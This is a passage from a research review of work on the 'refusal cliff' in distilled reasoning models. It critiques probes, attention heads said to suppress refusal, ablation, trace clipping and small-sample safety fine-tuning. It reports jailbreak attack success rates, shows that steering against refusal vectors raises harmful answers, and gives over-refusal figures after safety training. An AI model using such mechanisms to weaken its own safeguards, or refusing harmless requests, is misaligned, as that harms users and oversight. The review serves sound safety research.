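| Harmless prompt without alarming words, refused | high, high | low, high | low, high |

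The published curves correspond to the top three rows, on which all three accounts agree. Yin and colleagues cover the third row with well-aligned models, which mostly refuse harmful prompts. The accounts disagree on the bottom two rows.

XSTest, which includes the question about the Python process, consists partly of harmless prompts that look harmful. If a model's refusal score on these prompts stayed high during reasoning and fell sharply at the template, and the model then answered helpfully, the same curve that looks like a safety failure on AdvBench would accompany the right behaviour. Even if the model really was inclined to refuse and then reconsidered, the fall could not count as evidence of a fault.

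Harmless prompts that a model refuses are scarcer than harmful prompts that it doesn't refuse. *Symbolic Mechanistic Data Attribution* (2026) collected responses from Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct to 11,000 prompts. The model refused only 1.2% of the harmless prompts but failed to refuse 37.3% of the harmful ones. Questions that a model declines because it lacks the knowledge could provide more examples of refused harmless prompts. However, *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals* (2026) finds separate directions for these refusals and for safety refusals, although adding either one generally makes models refuse more. A low plateau on unanswerable questions might therefore only mean that the probe is specific to safety refusals.

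The result of such a test is hard to predict. In *Over-Refusal and Representation Subspaces* (2026), a direction fitted to refusals of harmful prompts placed wrongly refused harmless prompts among the prompts that the model had answered, as one would expect from a direction that tracks harm. *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* finds that, at the last template token, wrongly refused prompts lie with the refused harmful ones instead. The two results come from different models and probably from different positions and layers, which is a reason to run the test on the reasoning models themselves.

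Harmful prompts that the same model refuses would help in a different way, although the table gives them identical entries. The two small DeepSeek models should supply plenty of them. If the logit also drops at the template before a refusal, the template causes part of the drop. If the plateau is equally high for refused and answered prompts, its height doesn't predict whether the model will refuse. That result would fit suppression, under which the model starts from the same intention in both cases, but it would fit a harm signal equally well.

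*First Token Matters* (2026) examined the start of the reasoning trace and found that, on harmful prompts, words such as "Sorry" were suppressed in the deep layers whether or not the model eventually refused. The suppression therefore could not by itself explain the harmful answers.

In *Do Thinking Tokens Help with Safety?*, Ri, Panigrahi and Arora (2026) sorted traces by whether the final answer was a refusal. They did this separately for harmful and harmless prompts, so a difference between the groups can't be explained just by one group containing all the harmful prompts. They also confirmed that the text of the first generated token predicted the outcome poorly. Their four models include Phi-4-Reasoning but neither of the small DeepSeek models. In these four, the groups were least distinct in the middle of the trace, where Yin and colleagues see a strong intention to refuse.

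### Evidence in favour of an intention to refuse

Yin and colleagues' check on JailbreakBench could be stronger evidence than it looks. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B gives harmful answers to 32% of that benchmark's prompts. If the test included those prompts, labelled as answered, a probe that detected only whether prompts were harmful would get all of them wrong and could not exceed 68% accuracy. High accuracy would then be good evidence that the probe detects refusal. The paper doesn't say whether the test included those prompts, or whether its non-refusals were again responses to harmless prompts. Either way, the test doesn't examine the plateau.

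The gradual rise of the score is also some evidence that the probe tracks an assessment that develops as the model reasons. If the probe picked up the subject of the request, the score should jump as soon as the model has read the prompt and then stay level. But traces on harmful prompts also tend to accumulate remarks about risk and legality, and if the probe were sensitive to those, the score would rise gradually too. One way to separate these explanations would be to edit such remarks out of a trace and see whether the score still rises.

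The best evidence that the probe does more than correlate with harm comes from changing the model. When Yin and colleagues switch off attention heads that lower the refusal score at the template, the models also give fewer harmful answers. A probe that merely correlated with harm would be a poor guide to which heads to remove. *Refusing Everything Looks Safe* (2026) lacked this kind of support. It withdrew a claim about a model's internals that rested on a transferred probe, because the probe had not yet met the standard of selection by intervention. The head ablations partly meet that standard at the template, but not in the plateau. They can show that some heads at the template work against refusal, but not whether the model had been intending to refuse all along.

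## The attention heads said to suppress refusal

The template's tokens are nearly identical in every response, so only attention can make the hidden states at those tokens depend on the request or the trace. Yin and colleagues therefore looked for the cause of the cliff among the attention heads.

This argument explains how the information reaches the template, but not what happens to it afterwards. A head might copy in the fact that the trace ended with a list of steps without directly changing the refusal score, and an MLP in the same layer might then lower the score in response. Yin and colleagues looked for heads whose own output at the template lowers the score.

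### Scoring one head at a time

Yin and colleagues isolate Δh, the vector that one head adds to the residual stream at the cliff position, and apply the probe's weights to it:

s = W·Δh + b

The residual stream is a sum, so W·h at the last layer splits into one term for the embedding, one for each head and one for each MLP. A head with a negative term moves the hidden state towards the states that precede ordinary answers. Yin and colleagues call the heads with strongly negative terms "refusal suppression heads" and report that there are few of them.

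A made-up model with three heads and two-dimensional hidden states shows how this works. Its probe has W = (2, −1) and b = 0.

| Source | Vector added at the template | Contribution to the logit |
|---|---|---|
| Head A | (1, −1) | 3 |
| Head B | (−2, 1) | −5 |
| Head C | (1, 2) | 0 |
| Everything else | (0.5, 0.5) | 0.5 |
| Total | (0.5, 2.5) | −1.5 |

A logit of −1.5 gives a refusal score of 0.18. Without head B the logit would be 3.5 and the score 0.97, so B is a suppression head. Head C's vector is as long as B's but lies at right angles to W, so it has no direct effect on the logit. Head A supports refusal. *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just A Few Attention Heads* (2025) describes a search for heads like A in chat models. The search uses the refusal direction to find heads that safety depends on and then ablates them.

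Yin and colleagues describe s as close to 1 or close to 0, as if it were a probability. But the formula has no sigmoid, so s is a logit and can take any value. If s were a probability, a value near 0 would mean a strong push towards answering. Because s is a logit, 0 means no push, and suppression corresponds to negative values. The formula also adds b to every head's score, although b belongs to the probe and not to any head. This shifts all the scores equally without changing their order.

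But the order may depend partly on chance. Yin and colleagues built the probe as a standard linear layer in the software library PyTorch. By default, PyTorch starts each weight at a random value, between −0.016 and 0.016 for hidden states with 4,096 entries. If training made only about five small updates, W still consists largely of these random values, which affect a single head's score more than the probe's overall accuracy. Training the probe several times from different starting values would show which heads have negative scores every time.

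### What the scores leave out

The scores measure only a head's direct effect. Later layers also read the head's output, and their response can matter more. In the example, suppose that "everything else" includes an MLP that responds to head C by adding (−1, 1), which contributes −3. Removing C would also remove this response and raise the logit from −1.5 to 1.5, although C has a score of 0. The scores could also overstate the effect of a head whose output a later layer cancels.

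Another problem with using these scores to explain the cliff is that the cliff is a difference between two positions, and the scores describe only one. Suppose head A contributes 8 instead of 3 in the middle of the trace, and everything else is as in the table. The logit then falls from 3.5 in the middle of the trace to −1.5 at the template, and the refusal score falls from 0.97 to 0.18. Head A produced the whole fall by contributing less, while head B contributed −5 at both positions.

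B's output does not change at the template, but the attribution would still single it out as the only head with a negative score there. Ablation would seem to confirm this, since removing B brings the final refusal score back to 0.97. A researcher could easily conclude, wrongly, that B becomes active at the template and overrides the refusal.

A researcher could find the heads that produce the cliff by subtracting each head's contribution at several points on the plateau from its contribution at the template. Heads with a large negative change would account for the drop. Any of these that had only stopped supporting refusal would be missing from a list of heads with negative scores.

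### Switching the heads off

Yin and colleagues then tested the suppression heads by ablating them. They multiplied each selected head's output by a scaling factor γ, which they set to 0, and renormalised the output. They selected heads using thresholds of 1%, 3% and 10%.

To measure the effect, they ran the probe at the last token on JailbreakBench and recorded the refusal score. They also let the model write its answers on JailbreakBench and WildJailbreak and recorded the attack success rate. Ablating 10% of the heads more than doubled the refusal score. Ablating 3% brought the attack success rate below 10%, compared with 19 to 38% for the unmodified small DeepSeek models.

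These two results come from different ablations. Yin and colleagues measured refusal scores with 3% and 10% of heads ablated, but attack success rates only at 1% and 3%, because a model that has lost many heads may no longer generate coherent text. So the models whose refusal scores more than doubled at 10% were not tested on the answers they generate. Doubling is also a weak criterion, because a score that rises from 0.10 to 0.25 has more than doubled, but the probe would still predict that the model will answer rather than refuse.

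The published configurations of the two small DeepSeek models give the number of heads, and the percentages translate as follows:

| Model | Layers × heads per layer | All heads | 1% | 3% | 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 28 × 28 | 784 | 8 | 24 | 78 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 32 × 32 | 1,024 | 10 | 31 | 102 |

These counts assume that the percentages are of all heads, but the paper's wording is ambiguous. The abstract mentions a sparse set of heads that work against refusal, then says that "ablating just 3% of these heads" is enough, which literally means 3% of the sparse set. If that set had 78 heads, the experiment would have removed two or three, a far more striking result than removing 24. The description of the experiment also refers to percentages of "the identified attention heads", but it introduces the three thresholds as criteria for identifying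 suppression heads. That makes sense only if the percentages are of all heads, so 24 and 31 are the more likely numbers.

### How far the ablation supports a causal role

Yin and colleagues conclude that the ablation confirms the heads' causal role. The rise in the refusal score is weak evidence for this, because they chose the heads for lowering W·h. Subtracting the heads' outputs raises W·h almost by definition, unless later layers compensate, even if the model doesn't use the direction W. The fall in harmful answers is much better evidence, because the way they chose the heads doesn't guarantee it.

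But a model may also give fewer harmful answers because the ablation has damaged it. Writing usable instructions for something dangerous takes skill, and losing any 24 or 31 heads might reduce that skill. The usual control is to ablate the same number of randomly chosen heads, preferably from the same layers, and repeat this with several random choices. Yin and colleagues describe no such control in their text.

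*A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals* does compare refusal heads with random heads. In each of three models, it identifies the five heads that contributed most to a direction shared by knowledge- and safety-based refusals. Ablating these heads reduced the hidden states' component along this direction more than ablating random heads did, and inserting their outputs into runs on control prompts increased it. The paper does not claim to have found a complete causal circuit. The heads' effect on the shared direction is comparable to Yin and colleagues' result for the refusal score, but it is weaker evidence about behaviour than their attack success rates.

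The renormalisation is another reason for the random-head control. If it restores the attention output to its original length after some heads are ablated, it slightly amplifies the remaining heads, including those that support refusal. Some of the gain in safety could come from this amplification. Ablating random heads with the same renormalisation would show how much.

Damaging a model can also distort the measurement of refusal. *Breaking Refusal in the First Half* (2026) describes a search for a small group of heads behind refusal in Qwen2.5-1.5B, which has 336 heads. Removing all the attention in one middle layer left the refusal rate at 100%. The experimenters suspected a bug, but confirmed that the removal changed the model's predictions. When they removed attention from the earliest layers, they found by reading the responses that the model was writing strings of unrelated words.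 These contained no refusal phrases, so the model could appear to be complying.

In that experiment, gibberish counted as compliance because it contained no refusal phrase. An attack success rate has the opposite bias, since gibberish isn't harmful and so counts as safe. Yin and colleagues chose not to generate text at 10%, which shows that they knew the risk, but a model might already be partly impaired at 3%. Counting explicit refusals, or reading a sample of the answers, would show whether the ablated models actually refuse.

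Scores on ordinary tasks would help too. Yin and colleagues report results on two tests of knowledge and reasoning, MMLU-Pro and ARC-Challenge, for the models they repaired by fine-tuning. Their text gives no such scores for the ablated models, and no refusal rates on harmless prompts. The attack success rate would fall just as far if the ablation made a model refuse requests of every kind.

Ablating the heads from the start of the trace changes the model's reasoning, so the model may decide to refuse long before it reaches the template. The attack success rate would then fall, and the heads would have a causal effect on safety, but not through the cliff. A stricter test of the cliff would keep the trace that the unmodified model wrote, ablate the heads only at the template, and let the model answer from there.

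Yin and colleagues acknowledge that readers may remain unconvinced, and they list some limits of ablation. One is superposition, which means that a single vector in the model can mix directions that serve different tasks. A head that lowers the refusal score may also carry information needed for mathematics or for following instructions, and setting its output to zero removes that information too. This is another reason to test the ablated models on ordinary tasks.

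Another is self-repair, in which later parts of a model make up for a part a researcher has removed. In the three-head example, suppose another head starts to contribute −4 after head B is removed. The logit then rises only from −1.5 to −0.5, and B looks much less important than it was. Self-repair usually leads researchers to underestimate a head's importance, so it doesn't undermine a large observed effect. But the number of heads a researcher has to remove doesn't reliably show how many are normally involved. This kind of redundancy may also be why Qwen2.5-1.5B kept refusing after losing a whole layer of attention.

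### A controlled test with multiple-choice questions

*Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal* reports a head ablation with a random-head control and measures the effect on the model's output. The experiment uses chat models and multiple-choice questions about hazardous biology, chemistry and computer security. Llama-3.1-8B refuses some of these questions when they are presented without answer options. When it is given four options and told to reply with a single letter, it almost always picks one. The experimenters suspected that the heads that produce the letter were competing with refusal.

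They ranked the heads by direct contribution, much as Yin and colleagues did, but without a probe. They converted each head's output into logits for the tokens A, B, C and D, added the four together and averaged the sum over questions the model had answered correctly. They then ablated the highest-ranking heads on a separate set of questions.

They also removed the heads in two ways, first by setting their outputs to zero. This can disrupt a model simply because its later layers were trained with input from every head, so the experimenters also replaced each output with its average on open-ended questions that the model never refused. As a control, they ablated equal numbers of random heads from the same layers.

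The main result comes from questions that the model answered correctly in multiple-choice form but refused in at least six of ten open-ended runs. Ablating the top ten heads, about 1% of the model's 1,024, lowered the probability of the correct letter from 0.77 to about 0.65. The probability of the response beginning with "I", which opens 99.5% of this model's refusals, rose from less than 0.01 to about 0.05. Both forms of removal had this effect, while ablating random heads barely changed the probabilities.

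The control makes it likely that these particular heads compete with refusal, but they account for only a small part of the effect. Without the instruction to reply with a letter, the probability of "I" on such questions was about 0.5, ten times what the ablation achieved. The measurement also covers only the first token, so it doesn't show how many responses would have become refusals. In Qwen3-8B, refusal did not return at all, and the paper reports the same failure under a system prompt that forces a one-letter answer.

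The ablated heads lie in roughly layers 24 to 31 of Llama-3.1-8B. But when the experimenters estimated what the model would predict from each intermediate layer, the correct letter's probability rose steeply at layers 15 to 18. This is a reason for caution about direct attribution, because the heads with the largest direct contributions seem to write out a choice that the model has mostly made already. Yin and colleagues' suppression heads could similarly be passing on a result that other components computed earlier.

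The multiple-choice result also suggests a more ordinary explanation for those heads. A head can lower the chance of a refusal by promoting some other response. A reasoning model has to begin its answer at the template, and some heads there presumably promote words that open ordinary answers. The probe separates states before refusals from states before ordinary answers, so it would give such heads negative scores. They would be refusal suppression heads by definition, although they would normally help start an answer to any question. If so, they should have negative scores on recipe requests too, and ablating them should interfere with harmless answers.

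### The role of the MLP layers

Yin and colleagues say they concentrated on attention heads and left the MLPs, the encoding of token positions and the interactions between layers underexplored. In *Localizing Safety Alignment*, Zong, Mohanty and Krishnamachari (2026) examined the MLPs of one of the same models. They copied selected weights from RealSafe-R1-7B into DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, the model RealSafe was made from. Any change in behaviour must therefore come from the copied weights.

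Zong and colleagues' larger test used 100 harmful prompts that RealSafe refuses and the DeepSeek model answers. The DeepSeek model refused 61 of them when given RealSafe's MLP weights in every layer, and 8 when given RealSafe's attention weights instead. They read the answers themselves, so gibberish is less likely to have passed for refusal here. They found the same imbalance when they copied weights from a safety-trained model into Llama-3.1-8B. On 30 prompts selected from AdvBench, the MLP weights produced 17 refusals and the attention weights produced none.

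The MLP weights also made the DeepSeek model refuse 33 of 100 harmless prompts, selected in a similar way, while the attention weights made it refuse 2. Much of what RealSafe's MLPs learned seems to be a general readiness to refuse. An attack success rate can't reveal this kind of side effect, and switching off heads could just as well cause it.

Comparing the two sets of weights somewhat favours the MLPs. In this architecture, they hold about seven times as many weights as the attention layers, so copying them changes much more of the model. RealSafe refuses all 100 harmful prompts by construction, but the two partial transplants together account for at most 69 of those refusals. To refuse the rest, the model apparently needs both sets, or some of the few weights that neither transplant replaced.

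No single group of layers is responsible for the MLPs' effect either. Zong and colleagues divided the 28 layers into seven blocks of four and copied the MLP weights one block at a time. The most effective block, the third from the bottom, produced only 13 refusals. They then added blocks one by one, each time choosing the one that gave the most refusals. The count reached 64 with six blocks and fell to 61 with all seven. The layers' contributions to refusal therefore aren't additive, and a method that scores components separately will miss some of their combined effect.

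These results don't rule out the suppression heads. The transplants locate what safety training changed, which may not be what made the original model unsafe. In the three-head example, an MLP that contributed 5 would cancel head B's effect without altering B. But the DeepSeek model refused in 61 of 100 cases even though all its heads, including any suppression heads, kept their original weights. Those heads may still have behaved differently, because the new MLPs changed the vectors they read.

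Yin and colleagues' method could also measure the MLPs' part in the cliff directly, because the probe's weights apply to an MLP's output just as they do to a head's. Comparing the contributions of the MLPs and the heads on the plateau with their contributions at the template would show how much of the drop comes from each.

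## Cutting reasoning short, and training on the examples with the largest drop

Yin and colleagues tested two predictions that follow from their account. If something in the reasoning contributes to the drop at the template, a shorter trace should produce a smaller drop. If a tendency to refuse is already present in the models, a few training examples should be enough to make them refuse.

### Clipping the trace

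Thinking clipping means cutting a reasoning trace off partway, inserting the end-of-thinking template and letting the model answer. Yin and colleagues report that this shrinks the cliff and makes the model refuse more often. The template is unchanged, so the size of the cliff must depend at least partly on the removed text.

Jiang, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *SafeChain*, had earlier tested the extreme case, an empty trace in which the closing tag comes straight after the opening one. They also tried starting the trace with one short sentence to the effect that the request needs little thought. To lengthen traces, they replaced the closing tag whenever the model wrote one, until they had done so ten times or the trace had reached 10,000 tokens. These are the percentages of answers that the classifier Llama-Guard judged safe:

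| Trace | Distill-Qwen-7B, StrongReject | Distill-Qwen-7B, WildJailbreak | Distill-Llama-8B, StrongReject | Distill-Llama-8B, WildJailbreak |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 36.4 | 49.6 | 46.6 | 48.8 |
| Empty | 99.7 | 89.2 | 99.7 | 96.8 |
| Short opening sentence | 94.2 | 64.0 | 98.1 | 70.8 |
| Lengthened | 42.2 | 52.0 | 61.3 | 52.0 |

With an empty trace, both models give almost no harmful answers to the direct requests in StrongReject, so the closing tag alone doesn't turn a refusal into an answer. The harmful answers come when the model reasons first. But lengthened traces were slightly safer than ordinary ones, so more reasoning doesn't always mean less safety. Jiang and colleagues suggest that a long trace gives the model more chances to reconsider an unsafe plan. Part of the safety gain from an empty trace could come from answers too poor to be harmful, which count as safe.

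Clipping supports the idea that the content of the trace matters, but it also raises a problem for the refusal score. Suppose a model refuses when the experimenters cut its trace at the midpoint and complies when it finishes the trace, yet its refusal score is 0.9 both at the midpoint and just before the template. Something in the second half changed the outcome without changing the score. On Yin and colleagues' account, the second half supplied material that the suppression heads used at the template, while the intention to refuse stayed intact. Alternatively, the model moved towards complying during the second half, but the change didn't show up in the score until the template because the probe was trained only there.

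To separate these accounts, a researcher could cut each trace at many points and plot the refusal rate beside the refusal score. This would resemble the experiments in which Yamaguchi and colleagues resample from partial traces. It would also help show why the cliff shrinks. The refusal score climbs gradually at first, so cutting a trace early can shrink the cliff by lowering the score before the drop rather than raising the score after it. The increase in refusals suggests that the final score is higher in at least some cases.

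### Reasoning after an inserted end tag

Clipping relies on the model to stop reasoning at the closing tag, but Koh, Choi and colleagues (2026) found in *‹/think› Doesn't Stop Reasoning* that some models often continue. They studied two methods for saving computation on mathematics and science questions. Both check a model's provisional answers as it reasons, and insert the closing tag once the model seems confident in them or they stop changing. In some runs, the model kept reasoning in what should have been its answer and later wrote another closing tag.

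How often this happened depended heavily on the model. Averaged over five benchmarks, the rates under the two methods were 16% and 28% for DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B, and 34% and 23% for QwQ-32B. Both rates were below 3% for DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B and Qwen3-14B. Koh and colleagues looked most closely at the 14B distilled model on a set of mathematics problems. When that model closed its trace unprompted, it never wrote another tag. After an inserted tag, the rate rose with the share of the reasoning removed, reaching about 40% when that share was more than nine tenths.

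The text before the extra tag reads like a continuation of the trace. In the same setting, under one of the methods, this text had a median length of 836 tokens and contained "Wait" three times, while the text after the tag had 405 tokens and no "Wait". Across the five benchmarks, the length of the text before the tag correlated with the number of reasoning tokens that the cut saved (r = 0.67).

A model whose reasoning is cut short may therefore finish it after the template, so its refusal or compliance may not depend on the shortened trace alone. Nobody knows how often this happens on harmful prompts, because Koh and colleagues tested only mathematics and science. They also didn't test either of the two small DeepSeek models that Yin and colleagues rely on. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B lies between a distilled model that rarely resumes reasoning and one that often does.

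The shrinking cliff is more vulnerable to this problem than the increase in refusals is. If the model hasn't finished reasoning, its hidden state at an inserted tag may resemble its mid-trace states more than its states just before an answer. The refusal score would then stay close to the plateau, and the cliff would shrink even if the missing text had nothing to do with suppressing refusal.

An intervention by Koh and colleagues makes this more plausible. During the answer, they increased later tokens' attention to the inserted tag by adding a constant to its attention scores. With the constant added, the 14B model resumed its reasoning only 19% of the time on the 99 mathematics problems where it had previously done so. Adding the constant at other positions did not have the same effect. So an inserted tag can fail to move a model on to its answer partly because later tokens attend to it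 too weakly. The model's accuracy on those problems also fell from 91.9% to 79.8%, which suggests that the resumed reasoning had been useful.

The results with empty traces don't depend on a probe, so this objection to the shrinking cliff doesn't apply to them. For clipped traces, researchers could count the runs with an extra closing tag and check whether the cliff still shrinks when they leave those runs out.

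### The misalignment score

Yin and colleagues' other experiment uses the size of the drop to choose training examples, a method they call Cliff-as-a-Judge. They define a misalignment score for each prompt:

MS = I − I′

Here I is the highest refusal score during the reasoning, which they equate with the plateau, and I′ is the final refusal score. If a model's refusal score on a request for a phishing email peaks at 0.92 during the reasoning and ends at 0.14, the misalignment score is 0.78. If the refusal score had ended at 0.90, the model would probably have refused, and the misalignment score would be 0.02. A recipe request whose refusal score falls from a peak of 0.06 to 0.02 has a misalignment score of 0.04.

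Given a pool of prompts D and a budget of k examples, Yin and colleagues look for the subset S with the highest average score:

S = argmax (1/k) Σ MS(x), over all subsets of D with k prompts

Since each prompt's score doesn't depend on the others in the subset, this amounts to sorting the pool by misalignment score and keeping the top k. The pool had about 40,000 direct and adversarial training examples from WildJailbreak, and k was 700. Yin and colleagues then fine-tuned all the model's weights on the 700 examples in a single pass. At four examples per update, this took 175 updates, compared with about 10,000 for the whole pool.

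The method saves training time, but selecting examples still takes a lot of computation. Although the probe is tiny compared with a language model that judges answers, the reasoning model must process a complete trace for each prompt before that prompt can have a misalignment score, so scoring the pool takes about 40,000 traces.

The misalignment score is also biased towards long traces. Because I is a maximum, one stray high value is enough to raise it, and long traces have more chances of containing one. The method also skips harmful requests that the model fails to recognise as harmful. A cleverly disguised request might drop from 0.25 to 0.05, for a misalignment score of only 0.20, although the model answers it and needs correcting just as much. Yin and colleagues skip these requests deliberately because they want examples where the model recognises the harm and complies anyway.

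### Results with 700 examples

Yin and colleagues compared their selection with the full pool, a keyword rule for finding unsafe cases, and LlamaGuard as the judge. In the table below, "7B" is DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B and "8B" is DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B. The JailbreakBench and WildJailbreak columns give attack success rates (%), and the MMLU-Pro and ARC-Challenge columns give accuracy (%).

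| Training data | Examples | JailbreakBench 7B / 8B | WildJailbreak 7B / 8B | MMLU-Pro 7B / 8B | ARC-Challenge 7B / 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (baseline) | 0 | 31.2 / 32.0 | 38.0 / 19.0 | 45.4 / 42.7 | 41.8 / 40.7 |
| Full pool | about 40,000 | 1.0 / 2.5 | 1.0 / 2.0 | 42.9 / 40.7 | 39.9 / 41.3 |
| Keyword rule | 21,566 | 2.5 / 1.0 | 2.4 / 5.2 | 43.4 / 40.8 | 40.8 / 40.9 |
| LlamaGuard as judge | 5,616 | 1.5 / 4.0 | 1.8 / 6.5 | 43.7 / 40.8 | 40.4 / 40.5 |
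| Cliff selection | 700 | 3.0 / 5.0 | 6.0 / 6.0 | 44.7 / 41.7 | 41.2 / 41.4 |

Training on the 700 selected examples lowers the attack success rate from 19.0–38.0% to 3.0–6.0%, and training on the full pool lowers it to 1.0–2.5%. Averaged over both models and both benchmarks, the rate is 30.1% before training, 5.0% with the 700 examples and 1.6% with the full pool, so the 700 examples give about 88% of the improvement. Yin and colleagues call the safety comparable, which is fair for most purposes, but on WildJailbreak the 7B model gives six times as many harmful answers after training on the 700 examples as after training on the full pool.

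The paper has some inconsistencies in how it reports these results, though they don't change the overall findings. The abstract gives the selected share as 1.7% of the data, which fits 700 out of 40,000, but the paper also gives it as 1.3%, which would be about 520 examples. The introduction puts the attack success rate below 5%, but three of the four rates in the table are 5.0% or 6.0%. The appendix names only the 7B model as the base for fine-tuning, but the table reports results for both models.

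Models also lose less accuracy with cliff selection than with the full pool. On MMLU-Pro, the 7B model loses 0.7 points instead of 2.5, and the 8B model loses 1.0 instead of 2.0. Yin and colleagues attribute this to the quality of the selected examples. But 175 updates change a model less than 10,000 do, so training on any 700 examples might have preserved its abilities about as well.

### Whether other examples would work as well

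The table has no row for 700 randomly chosen examples, so it can't show that the size of the drop was a good basis for selection. The three other methods differ from cliff selection in both which examples they use and how many.

A more demanding comparison would use 700 random examples from the 5,616 that LlamaGuard selected. A prompt gets a high misalignment score when the probe rates it as harmful and the model seems about to answer it. LlamaGuard identifies much the same cases from the model's answers, but the misalignment score also favors prompts with a high plateau. Yin and colleagues' account implies that the model's behavior should be easy to repair on these prompts, because the intention to refuse is already there, and harder to repair on harmful prompts that it answered after a low plateau. Training one copy of the model on the high-plateau prompts and another on the low-plateau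 prompts would test this directly.

A random baseline does exist for a related dataset. Jiang and colleagues took 50,000 instructions from WildJailbreak, had the 70-billion-parameter DeepSeek distilled model write five responses to each, and kept the roughly 40,000 instructions for which all five were safe. In *STAR-1*, Wang, Tu and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B on the resulting data. The model's average rate of safe answers over four benchmarks rose from 45.4% to 70.6% with all 40,000 examples and to 67.1% with 1,000 random ones. Training on a random fortieth of the data therefore gave 86% of the improvement, close to the 88% that Yin and colleagues get from cliff selection.

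The two percentages aren't conclusive, because even the full version of that dataset leaves the model far less safe than Yin and colleagues' training does. Random examples might be enough for the easy part of an improvement but not the rest. Still, given this result, a small subset that does nearly as well as the whole dataset isn't very impressive unless it also beats a random subset of the same size.

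The training responses may matter more than the prompts. Jiang and colleagues also fine-tuned the 7B model on the same 40,000 instructions with safe responses from GPT-3.5, which contained no reasoning traces. The rate of safe answers on WildJailbreak was 96.8%, compared with 61.2% when the responses came with traces from the 70B model. But the score on LiveCodeBench, a coding benchmark, fell from 39.3% to 14.5%. Yin and colleagues use MMLU-Pro and ARC-Challenge, which don't measure coding and could miss a loss of this kind.

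Yin and colleagues describe their pool as the WildJailbreak training set and don't say whether its responses include reasoning traces. Their results with the full pool, 1.0% and 2.0% attack success on WildJailbreak, are much closer to those from the GPT-3.5 responses. If the responses had no traces, fine-tuning may have taught the models to skip or shorten their reasoning before a refusal. Given how safe both models are with an empty trace, that alone could explain much of the improvement. Refusal-score curves and trace lengths for the fine-tuned models would show whether fine-tuning repaired the cliff or bypassed it in this way.

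### STAR-1 and over-refusal

STAR-1 is a set of 1,000 training examples that Wang and colleagues chose without looking at any hidden states. They collected 529,816 harmful instructions from 18 sources and removed near-duplicates, which left 40,961. GPT-4o sorted these into eight categories of harm. DeepSeek-R1, with the relevant safety policy in its prompt, then wrote a reasoning trace and answer for each instruction. GPT-4o graded the results for safety, use of the right policy and sound reasoning, and 2,368 got full marks on all three. Wang and colleagues thinned out the most common sources and categories until 1,000 remained.

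They used the same 1,000 examples for five distilled models. On JailbreakBench, the rate of unsafe answers fell from 63% to 2% for the 7B model and from 58% to 1% for the 8B model. On WildJailbreak, it fell from 50.0% to 12.4% and from 46.8% to 7.2%, respectively. These results show that training on about 1,000 examples can make the same models refuse most harmful requests, even when the examples are chosen without regard to the cliff. They don't show which selection method is better, because the baselines on JailbreakBench are about twice as high as Yin and colleagues'.

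The choice of examples still made a difference. When Wang and colleagues used 1,000 examples with lower grades, the 7B model's average rate of safe answers was 83.9% instead of 93.3%. But GPT-4o graded the quality of the responses, whereas the misalignment score measures how the model reacts to the prompt. The success of STAR-1 fits the broad claim that these models can refuse and need little training to do so, but it doesn't particularly support the claim that the drop at the template identifies the best examples.

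Training that lowers attack success can also make models refuse harmless but alarming-looking requests. Wang and colleagues noticed this in their models on XSTest, and *First Token Matters* found the same problem in a separate test of the two small DeepSeek models. After training on STAR-1, attack success on AdvBench fell from 35.0% to zero for the 8B model and from 50.3% to zero for the 7B model. The over-refusal score on XSTest rose from 5.2% to 25.2% for the 8B model and from 13.2% to 41.6% for the 7B model.

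As with the head ablation, Yin and colleagues report no measure of over-refusal, so part of the improvement in their table may come from the model refusing more readily in general. *First Token Matters* reports an extreme example of over-refusal with SafePath, which trains a model to begin its reasoning with a phrase about safety. SafePath cut the 8B model's attack success on WildJailbreak to 0.8%, the lowest of any method tested, but its over-refusal score was 74.8%.

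Wang and colleagues reduced over-refusal by adding up to 915 harmless requests that resembled the harmful ones, each with a helpful answer. Across two models, the average share of XSTest prompts that were not wrongly refused rose from 68.9% to 78.1%, while the average rate of safe answers fell from 94.0% to 90.3%. Cliff-as-a-Judge would not select most harmless requests, because their refusal scores are low throughout. It might select those with alarming wording if the probe responds to such wording. The effect on over-refusal would then depend on whether the training responses answer these requests or refuse them.

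## A drop at the first generated token in the same distilled models

Yin and colleagues assume, in both their diagnosis and their repair, that refusal fails at the end of the trace. *First Token Matters* examines the same two small DeepSeek models and DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B, and finds that refusal drops at the first token the model generates. The paper calls this onset refusal collapse.

### Refusal vectors from a chat model

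The experimenters paired each reasoning model with an instruction-tuned chat model of the same family and size, identified the directions the chat model uses when it refuses, and measured how far the reasoning model's hidden states point along those directions. They didn't train a probe on the reasoning models.

They first looked for the chat model's safety heads, the attention heads that contribute most to refusal. A language model rewrote harmful prompts into harmless ones with nearly the same wording, such as changing "how to make a bomb" to "how to build a model". Using up to 50 such pairs, they estimated how much each connection inside the chat model affects its preference between "Sure" and "I" as the next word, then added up the estimates for each head. They kept the top 200 heads, far more than Yin and colleagues removed to lower attack success. That is about a fifth of the heads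 in the Llama model and a quarter of those in the 7B Qwen model.

The experimenters then ran the chat model on harmful prompts with and without its safety heads and compared the hidden states. A change in one layer carries over into all the layers above it, so they subtracted the previous layer's change to isolate what happened in each layer. Averaged over tokens and prompts, this gives one refusal vector per layer, v, which points the way the working safety heads push the hidden state. The refusal projection strength at token t is an average over all L layers:

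S(t) = (1/L) Σ h(l, t)·v(l)

This measure doesn't use a sigmoid, which can exaggerate a drop in the refusal score. However, the deep layers probably dominate the average because their hidden states have larger norms.

Vectors from one model could be meaningless in another, so the experimenters tested them by steering the two small reasoning models. On JailbreakBench, pushing the hidden states against the vectors raised the attack success rate from 45% to 75% for the 8B model and from 59% to 87% for the 7B model. Pushing along the vectors lowered it to 21% and 27%. The increases are better evidence than the decreases that the vectors affect refusal, because damaging a model is unlikely to make it write more harmful answers.

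### The size of the drop

As the two models in a pair process a harmful prompt, the reasoning model's projection partly follows the chat model's. At the first generated token, the reasoning model's projection falls sharply while the chat model's stays high.

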